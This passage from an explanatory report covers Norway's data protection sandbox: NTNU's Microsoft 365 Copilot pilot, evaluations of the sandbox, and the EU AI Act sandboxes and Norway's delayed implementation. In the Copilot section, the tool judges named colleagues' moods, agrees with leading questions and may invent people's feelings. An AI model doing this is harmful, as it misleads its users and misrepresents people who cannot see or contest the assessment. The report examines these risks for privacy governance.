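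Datatilsynet later gave NTNU advice on meeting them. The privacy notice should state whether the university uses the AI tool for a given task, for what purpose and on what legal basis, and briefly explain how the tool works. Where possible, NTNU should write directly to the people concerned. It should also label content made with generative AI, especially when the content includes personal data, so that people can more easily exercise their rights.

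A privacy notice may come too late, though. *Pilotere Copilot for Microsoft 365* (Skipenes, Blichfeldt and colleagues, 2024), NTNU's report on its own project, gives the example of someone e-mailing a public body. The sender is unlikely to look up the privacy notice first, and cannot control whether an AI tool uses the message once it is sent.

### An assistant with its user's access rights

In November 2023, Microsoft launched Microsoft 365 Copilot, a paid addition to Word, Outlook, Teams and the other office programs. When an employee gives it an instruction, Copilot searches the files, e-mails, calendars and chats that the employee can open. It adds what it finds to the instruction, and a language model writes the answer. An ordinary chatbot does not automatically have access to an organisation's own information.

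NTNU, which has about 9,000 employees and 43,000 students, wanted to know how a large public organisation could become "Copilot ready". In the spring of 2024 it tested Copilot with a limited group in its IT department. The tests focused on three uses: gathering material for a policy study and drafting it, writing minutes of recorded meetings, and handling cases by e-mail. Datatilsynet narrowed the e-mail task to checking whether an application to a master's programme is complete. As far as Datatilsynet knew, no other supervisory authority had yet assessed Copilot against data protection law.

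Skipenes and colleagues rejected the argument, which NTNU heard throughout the project, that Copilot created no new risk because it only used information the employee could already see. An employee could in theory judge a colleague's mood by reading all their messages, but this might take many hours, whereas Copilot could do it in seconds. Copilot did answer questions about the mood of named people. It also tended to agree with leading questions, and it could probably invent feelings when it had too little information. The colleague had no way of finding out that anyone had asked. Datatilsynet concluded that there would hardly be a valid legal basis for having Copilot assess a colleague's behaviour or performance.

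Speed also changes the consequences of poor access control. In June 2024, the newspaper *Khrono* reported that job applicants' CVs and the hiring committees' assessments had been open to every employee at the University of Oslo. The university argued that harm was less likely because an employee would have had to search for the documents or come across them by chance. Datatilsynet usually gives such an argument some weight, but it is considerably weaker if employees have an assistant that retrieves documents from obscure folders without anyone looking for them. In Datatilsynet's experience, such access control mistakes are very common.

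Copilot also creates personal data. Under the GDPR, a statement about an identifiable person is personal data even if it is incorrect, a prediction or an assumption. If Copilot invents something about a student, NTNU must correct or delete it without delay, which it can do only if somebody notices the error. Ordinary meeting minutes contain names, roles and a summary of the discussion. With Copilot, NTNU would also process recordings of people's voices, a full transcript and, depending on the settings, a record of who spoke when and for how long. The policy study might not have involved any personal data until Copilot searched the author's e-mails for relevant material.

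Public bodies have an additional reason to keep information separate. A person who applies for two jobs at NTNU is one individual under data protection law but has two cases, and the assessment in one must not influence the other. Copilot does not keep the cases separate if the same employee has access to both, and it does not distinguish drafts from final documents.

### One tool, many purposes

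NTNU wanted to give other organisations material they could reuse. Its 161-page report includes a proposed impact assessment for Copilot that is more than 70 pages long. NTNU assessed the technology as a whole and proposed legitimate interest as the legal basis for "Copilot in the operational phase".

Datatilsynet supported the report in general but not this part. Copilot is a means of processing personal data, and an organisation can use it for many purposes with different legal bases. NTNU had not assessed any specific use, so its document did not meet the requirements for an impact assessment in Article 35 of the GDPR. Public authorities also cannot rely on legitimate interest when they perform their public tasks. Anyone who copies the assessment therefore gets a useful description of the tool, its risks and 41 possible measures, but must still do most of the legal work.

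Datatilsynet advised NTNU to start with its record of processing activities, the list of what an organisation does with personal data and why. For each activity, NTNU should describe what Copilot would change, from the user's instruction to the finished answer, and then check whether the existing legal basis still covers the activity. Greater efficiency can count in favour of using Copilot, but NTNU would have to consider how much better Copilot serves the purpose, whether another method would do as well, and how much more Copilot intrudes on privacy. One impact assessment may cover several similar activities. But an organisation with hundreds of activities could hardly finish this work for everyone at once, so Datatilsynet thought it would rarely be responsible or lawful to switch on Copilot for all employees.

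This approach is legally sound, but it is hard to carry out with a tool whose purpose in practice changes with each instruction. An employee who is allowed to use Copilot for meeting minutes can ask it about something else straight afterwards. Datatilsynet recommended clear rules, training in writing narrow instructions, and checks afterwards. NTNU, which has more than 70,000 users in its systems, had already called it "utopian" to rely on getting users to behave in a certain way. Datatilsynet acknowledged that full control was unrealistic and that it did not know how an organisation could ensure that every new purpose was compatible with the original one.

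Technical limits would be more dependable. Skipenes and colleagues recommended turning off Copilot's access to places that employees regard as private or informal, such as chats and e-mail. Datatilsynet found that NTNU could exclude Teams chats but lacked the most important limit, a setting to exclude a user's mailbox. Datatilsynet called on Microsoft to develop one. NTNU could encrypt sensitive files to keep Copilot out, but it would need to know which files those were.

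The customer is thus responsible for the data, although the supplier controls the settings. Microsoft assumes that its customers have classified their documents and restricted access to them. It also turns on many new functions by default, so administrators have to find them and turn them off. NTNU found that keeping up could mean reading dozens of pages of notices a week, and that customers have to accept Microsoft's terms in full. It recommended having a plan for leaving the service. Datatilsynet expected suppliers to take such problems seriously. The project did not examine Microsoft's role under the GDPR or the transfer of data out of Europe.

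Datatilsynet's *Simplifai and NVE, exit report* had already approached this problem from the buyer's side, calling for practical examples of the requirements public bodies can set when they buy machine learning systems. Such requirements may work well with a small Norwegian supplier that wants the contract, but they give a single university much less influence over a standard product it already depends on.

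### A log of everything employees ask

Copilot stores each instruction and answer in a hidden folder in the employee's mailbox. Certain administrators can search this log, and NTNU did not know whether employees who deleted their history also deleted the copy available to administrators. Copilot can also send an instruction for review if it meets criteria the employer has set.

Here the regulation that limited Secure Practice's customers applies to the tool itself. Because employees use Copilot in nearly all their daily programs, the log can reveal a great deal about their working day. Datatilsynet thought it likely that the ban on monitoring could cover the log. But it understood the log's main purpose to be maintaining the quality of the service, which may fall under the exception for administering the network. The log may therefore be lawful as long as the employer uses it only for that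 purpose. A manager who searched it to see how hard someone works would be outside the exception.

### NTNU's decision and what followed

Skipenes and colleagues also found that Copilot could condense large files in minutes, a job that might take a person several days. It worked best for employees who already knew the task and could spot Copilot's mistakes. For some tasks, checking the answer took longer than doing the work by hand. Skipenes and colleagues advised particular caution in the exercise of public authority. Datatilsynet agreed, and added that using Copilot would generally be ruled out for tasks centred on people or their personal data.

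NTNU decided not to introduce Microsoft 365 Copilot across the university, partly because it did not think its information was in good enough order. It would start with selected roles and proceed in small steps. Datatilsynet gave other Norwegian organisations much the same advice and suggested they first consider narrower tools, such as a transcription service or a chatbot limited to selected and checked sources.

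Some of this work reached others before the exit report was finished. Vestland fylkeskommune's *Utdrag fra midtvegsrapport* (2025), an extract from a report completed in May 2024, describes close contact with NTNU during the project. The county's later impact assessment, *DPIA Copilot M365* (2025), excludes specific processes in human resources, management and teaching because Microsoft had not disclosed enough about what happens to the data. It also gives each unit a checklist for its own assessments, which is closer to Datatilsynet's method than NTNU's single assessment was. Datatilsynet's *Skriftlig innspill til Malthe-Sørenssen-utvalget* suggested that universities coordinate their impact assessments of new digital tools, which might spare each of them from repeating NTNU's work.

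According to NTNU's *AI tools*, the university now offers all staff and students a simpler product, Copilot Chat, and its own service, GPT NTNU. It is unclear how many employees, if any, have the full Microsoft 365 Copilot. The guidance in NTNU's *Copilot* tells staff not to use the chat service for student or employee cases and to avoid entering names and other direct personal data. Only operations and security staff in the IT department can open the logs, and NTNU does not allow them to be used to check up on people or investigate cheating. Deleted conversations disappear from the mailbox after 30 days but may remain in backups for up to six months.

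The frequent changes that NTNU described in 2024 have continued. Its IT director approved a revised assessment of Copilot Chat in October 2025. Microsoft then began expanding the chat function in Outlook, and from 19 March 2026 NTNU restricted employees to the version in Teams until it had reassessed privacy and security.

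## What assessments found and how the sandbox bears on the EU AI Act

Datatilsynet had completed ten projects when the consultancy Agenda Kaupang delivered its evaluation in May 2023. Stenstadvold and colleagues held 25 interviews or conversations: 13 with outside experts and organisations, six with participants, four with officials in the ministries that funded the sandbox, and two with Datatilsynet's staff. They also had experts in technology and law read the exit reports. They did not study cost-effectiveness, so it remains unknown whether Datatilsynet could have achieved more with the same money through ordinary guidance or inspections.

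### Large gains for participants, less for everyone else

All the participants the evaluators interviewed said the project had met their needs. Several particularly valued having someone knowledgeable question their choices. One large organisation said it had got 80 to 90 per cent of the way towards an ambitious goal. A participant whose product was in a legal grey area now understood the risks and its responsibilities well enough to launch the product and approach customers.

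Some participants thought that private lawyers could have done part of the legal work, but several said an assessment from Datatilsynet carried more weight. Stenstadvold and colleagues concluded that the participants could hardly have gained as much elsewhere. This is plausible, since no law firm can speak for the regulator. But the evidence comes mostly from organisations that had received months of free help, and some of the companies welcomed the publicity. Comparing participants with applicants that Datatilsynet had turned down would have been a better test.

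The projects' main weakness was technical. Datatilsynet's staff could not match the expertise of the most advanced participants or give adequate technical advice to those with less expertise. Staff agreed that the projects should have given technology more attention. They had sometimes assumed that a project had to solve its legal problem first, when a technical change might have removed the problem.

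The exit reports also varied in quality. Some gave developers solid advice, while others mostly described the project. They seldom referred to earlier decisions or to guidance from the European Data Protection Board, where Europe's data protection authorities agree on common interpretations. This made it hard for lawyers to tell whether a conclusion followed established practice or was Datatilsynet's own reading. The distinction matters more here than in an ordinary guide because Datatilsynet prefers sandbox questions on which the law is unsettled. Slow internal approval also delayed others' use of the reports.

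Datatilsynet publicised the results through a newsletter, podcasts, webinars and more than 30 conference talks. The newsletter grew from 115 recipients in August 2021 to 591 in March 2023, and podcast episodes mostly had between 600 and 800 listeners. Several outside experts thought this mainly reached people who already followed Datatilsynet. They also thought it had too little contact with universities and large technology companies. Datatilsynet could not say whether they were right, because it had done little to measure who used the material.

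Stenstadvold and colleagues recommended more technical expertise, faster approval, permanent project managers, more reports covering several projects, and possibly priority areas like those of the British sandbox. Some later changes fit this advice, including the round for banks, the shorter reports and the full-time coordinator, although Datatilsynet may have had other reasons for them. No later evaluation has tested whether the results now reach more people.

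### A partner that can also impose fines

The evaluation briefly noted that staff who normally carried out inspections could find it hard to switch to advising, and that some lawyers disliked giving advice they were not completely sure of. Paul and Åm made this problem of roles the main subject of their December 2025 study. They analysed annual reports, project plans, exit reports and seminar transcripts, and interviewed three Datatilsynet officials between August and October 2024. They did not interview participants or the people whose data the projects used. The study is therefore good evidence of how officials understood their work, but weaker evidence of how the sandbox affected anyone else.

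Paul and Åm worry that a regulator that gets used to solving problems together with organisations may lose its critical distance from them. They point to the NAV and AVT projects, in which Datatilsynet found the legal basis for training a model weak and then looked for ways to change the law. One official said that when the law hindered innovation, the goal was to raise this with the ministry. Paul and Åm find it problematic for an authority that enforces data protection law to treat it as an obstacle. They also suspect that the need for trust leads officials to tone down their objections in public.

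The officials replied that the advice is not binding and that Datatilsynet can still enforce the law against participants. They also said the sandbox excludes clearly illegal projects and those with little public value, and does not take up questions outside a project's agreed scope or Datatilsynet's mandate. On PrevBOT, an official said the answer need not be a clear yes or no, but could be to "do it this way".

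The NAV case gives Paul and Åm's criticism only partial support. Datatilsynet told NAV openly that its legal basis was doubtful and left the choice to the legislature. The risk is greater when officials settle a doubtful point in the participant's favour, because outsiders then have little reason to look at it again. Officials also hoped the sandbox would make them better inspectors, since they would know what to ask, but they gave no example of this happening.

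The officials largely shared the criticism about follow-up. "When we're finished with a project, we're finished with the project," one of them said. They were surprised that NAV, with its size and political influence, had not obtained the legal change. Datatilsynet was also unlikely to inspect a participant later. In 2023 it had 68 employees, received more than 4,200 new cases and carried out 119 inspections. One official described how hard it was to put off enforcement to make time for the sandbox. Without follow-up, Datatilsynet cannot know which recommendations participants followed or whether the advice worked in practice.

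Paul and Åm's third criticism is that an internal committee decides what counts as valuable to society, and the public cannot fully see how. One official summed up the main criterion as "helping many by helping one". Officials also wanted a mix of mature and early projects and had not intended the public sector to dominate, but they would not give details of the projects they had excluded. It is reasonable to keep a rejected start-up's business idea confidential, but Datatilsynet could describe its reasons for rejecting a project in general terms. Its ministry had asked it to explain its choice of projects in the annual report and, where relevant, why it had turned others down.

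### How the AI Act's sandboxes differ

The EU's AI Act requires each member state to have at least one AI sandbox, alone or together with other countries. Article 57 sets out what the sandboxes are for and what participants get. Article 58 leaves the detailed rules to the European Commission and makes access free for small companies, apart from exceptional costs. Article 59 deals with personal data. The sandboxes are for providers, meaning those who develop an AI system or have one developed, and then sell it or put it into use under their own name.

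| | Datatilsynet's sandbox | AI Act sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Legal field | The GDPR and other privacy laws | The AI Act, and other laws when the responsible authority takes part |
| Fines | Datatilsynet does not intend to use fines or other corrective measures during the project | No fines if the participant follows the agreed plan and the guidance in good faith |
| Reuse of personal data | Requires a legal basis in existing law | Permitted for some systems in the public interest, on strict conditions |
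| Testing | Participants test on their own equipment, and Datatilsynet gives advice | Authorities supervise development and testing, which may take place in real-world conditions |
| Value of the exit report | Guidance without formal effect | Counts in the provider's favour when others assess whether the system conforms to the Act |
| Publication | Datatilsynet publishes the report | Only if the provider and the authority both agree |

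The Act gives participants a legal right to protection from fines, whereas Datatilsynet has only said that it does not intend to fine them. The Act's protection can also cover fines under the GDPR, if the data protection authority actively helped supervise the project and gave guidance on that law. The Act leaves authorities' other powers in place, so they can still order a participant to change or stop what it is doing. Datatilsynet's statement covers such orders as well as fines. Participants in both kinds of sandbox remain liable for harm to others.

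Some researchers fear that the Act's protection goes too far. Paul and Åm cite the legal researcher Nathan Genicot, who warned that testing high-risk systems on real people without strict enforcement would in practice amount to an exemption. The officials they interviewed doubted that regulators would learn as much in a sandbox with exemptions. Datatilsynet has largely avoided the problem because many of its projects were at an early stage and it only gave advice.

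Article 59 addresses the difficulty that stopped NAV. It lets participants develop, train and test certain systems using personal data that was lawfully collected for another purpose. The system must serve a substantial public interest in one of several fields, which include health, critical infrastructure and the quality of public services. Participants may use the data only if it is necessary to meet the Act's requirements for high-risk AI and anonymised or synthetic data would not be enough. They must keep the data in a separate, protected environment, must not use the processing to make decisions about the people concerned, and must delete the data afterwards.

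A model like NAV's might qualify if it counted as high-risk. NAV could then train it in the sandbox without the new statute that Datatilsynet recommended. NAV would still need a legal basis for using the model afterwards, and for retraining it on new cases once the project had ended. Simplifai's archiving tool would be less likely to qualify, because a system that only sorts e-mail is unlikely to be high-risk.

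NTNU's Copilot project probably would not fit in an AI Act sandbox, because NTNU was the customer for a finished product, not its provider. Many municipalities and companies are in the same position because they buy AI rather than build it.

The rules on exit reports give providers a stronger reason to take part. Before high-risk systems reach the market, they must pass through a conformity assessment, which checks that they meet the Act's requirements. A provider's exit report does not replace this assessment, but the provider can use it as documentation, and the bodies that carry out or supervise assessments must take the report into account positively. Outsiders may never see the report, however, and the officials Paul and Åm spoke to saw this as a key difference from the Norwegian model. When a participant uses Article 59, the authority normally has to publish a short summary of the project,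 and sandboxes must also publish annual reports or extracts from them. Neither would give another hospital the detailed reasoning it finds in Datatilsynet's reports.

### Did Norway influence the Act?

Datatilsynet's first sandbox projects began in March 2021, and the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April. The proposal included national sandboxes and a rule on reusing personal data in them, so results from Norway cannot have shaped either provision. The Commission could have drawn on the plan for the Norwegian sandbox, which had been public since January 2020, but it also had other examples, including the British sandbox and those in finance.

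The Norwegian sandbox may have influenced later versions of the Act. According to Europalov, a Norwegian database of EU legislation, the European Parliament adopted its position in June 2023 and reached a compromise with the member states that December. The protection from fines and the provisions on exit reports were added to the Commission's proposal during the negotiations. By then Datatilsynet had published several exit reports. But the British authority had published its own in 2020, so the Act's use of the term does not prove that anyone copied Norway. The Act also differs from the Norwegian model on the points Datatilsynet considered most important, since it gives participants formal advantages and does not require publication.

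In 2022, during negotiations over the AI Act, Datatilsynet discussed its experience at an international workshop with its British counterpart and members of the European Parliament. Stenstadvold and colleagues report that it belonged to a European network of sandboxes with the British and French authorities, and had met authorities from several other countries that wanted to hear about its work. Datatilsynet also commented formally on the European AI rules. According to Paul and Åm, its officials argued in interviews and formal statements that those who run AI sandboxes need a clearly defined role. Paul and Åm still find the Act remarkably vague on what a good sandbox looks like, so this argument had limited effect if lawmakers heard it.

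Researchers have also looked to the Norwegian case for lessons on the Act's sandboxes. Paul and Åm mention work by Genicot, by Ranchordas and Vinci, and by Ruschemeier. These publications date from 2024 and 2025, after negotiators had agreed on the Act's text. The Commission could have used them when it wrote the detailed rules, but it is unclear whether it did.

Sweden and Denmark later set up similar schemes, both of which offered guidance in dialogue with participants. The Swedish data protection authority ran a pilot in 2022 and 2023 on federated learning between health care providers, the method Finterai had proposed for banks. In 2024 the Danish authority opened an AI sandbox together with Denmark's digitalisation agency. The Nordic authorities work closely together, so the Swedish and Danish ones very likely learned from the Norwegian projects. But all three could also have learned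 from the British authority, and the timing alone does not show how much came from Norway.

### Three authorities for Norway's AI Act sandbox

Datatilsynet's experience did not make it the host of Norway's new sandbox. In Digitaliserings- og forvaltningsdepartementet's *Tildelingsbrev Datatilsynet 2025* (2025), a letter of instruction from June 2025, the ministry responsible for digitalisation placed the sandbox in KI Norge, a unit of Digdir. Three authorities are to develop and run it together:

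- Digdir, through KI Norge, hosts the sandbox and led the planning. KI Norge is also meant to promote responsible use of AI in the public and private sectors.
- Nkom, the Norwegian Communications Authority, coordinates supervision under the AI Act, gives guidance on the Act and is Norway's contact point with the EU.
- Datatilsynet takes part in projects that involve personal data and supervises that part of them.

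The Act requires data protection authorities to be involved when a project processes personal data, so Datatilsynet's place in this arrangement is not in itself a sign of influence. Its practical experience probably matters more. The ministry ordered a joint working group to propose how to organise the sandbox, and Datatilsynet was the only one of the three that had run a sandbox for AI and privacy. *Sandkasser etter KI-forordningen* (Schultz), in which Digdir presented the new scheme, lists cooperation with Datatilsynet and Nkom alongside work already done in Lithuania, the Netherlands and Luxembourg.

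The new sandbox also has a more commercial purpose. The ministry wants it to strengthen competitiveness and bring AI systems developed in Norway to market, especially to benefit start-ups and small and medium-sized companies. Large public bodies with mature projects, which did well in Datatilsynet's sandbox, would not have the same priority. Applicants may also find it harder to know which authority to ask. A hospital with a new diagnostic model could have questions for all three, and the ministry told the authorities to agree on who gives guidance on what.

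The working group had to plan before it knew the European rules. The ministry asked it to take account of the Commission's forthcoming regulation on sandboxes but wanted the final proposal by 14 November 2025. The Commission published its draft on 2 December. It adopted the final version on 10 November 2026, according to Europalov's *Kommisjonens gjennomføringsforordning (EU) 2026/2487* (2026). The regulation contains rules for setting up, running and supervising the sandboxes.

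### The position in late 2026

EU countries originally had until August 2026 to open their sandboxes, and the Commission's rules came three months after that deadline. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported that the Council gave final approval to amendments to the Act in June. The changes took effect on 27 July and appear to move the deadline for national sandboxes to August 2027. A Council version of the amendment proposal also provided for wider use of sandboxes and real-world testing, and for an EU-level sandbox from 2028.

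Norway is further behind. It takes part in the EU's single market through the European Economic Area (EEA) agreement, and the Act does not apply there until the parties add it to that agreement and Norway passes its own law. The government had planned for a Norwegian AI law to take effect in late summer 2026. In August, then digitalisation minister Karianne Tung told the news agency NTB that the government now aimed to present a bill in spring 2027. She said progress also depended on negotiations with the EU about adaptations for the EEA, according to Digi.no's *Nye EU-regler for KI, Norge og EØS henger ennå langt etter* (2026).

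*Europe’s AI Delay Reaches Norway* (Teige, 2026) reports that the government began a consultation on the EU's amendments on 30 October. Tung's successor, Torgeir Micaelsen, said the changes would give businesses simpler requirements and more opportunities to test new products. Until the law is in place, KI Norge can prepare the sandbox and give advice, but it cannot offer participants the Act's protection from fines or permission to reuse personal data.

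Datatilsynet's own sandbox seems to be continuing. In its 2025 letter, the ministry treated it as separate from the sandbox the three authorities were being asked to build. The child welfare conclusions reported in October 2026 may have come from Datatilsynet's sandbox. The two sandboxes could overlap when a provider's main difficulty is the GDPR. Datatilsynet's would still be the natural choice for organisations that buy AI and for projects without AI, such as the banks' data sharing.

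National schemes of this kind may also get more attention from the EU. On 9 September 2026, the Commission proposed a Council recommendation on regulatory sandboxes in general. It would not be binding, but *National Regulatory Sandboxes* (Divissenko, 2026) argues that it could help simplify regulation from the bottom up and support a shared European culture of innovation.
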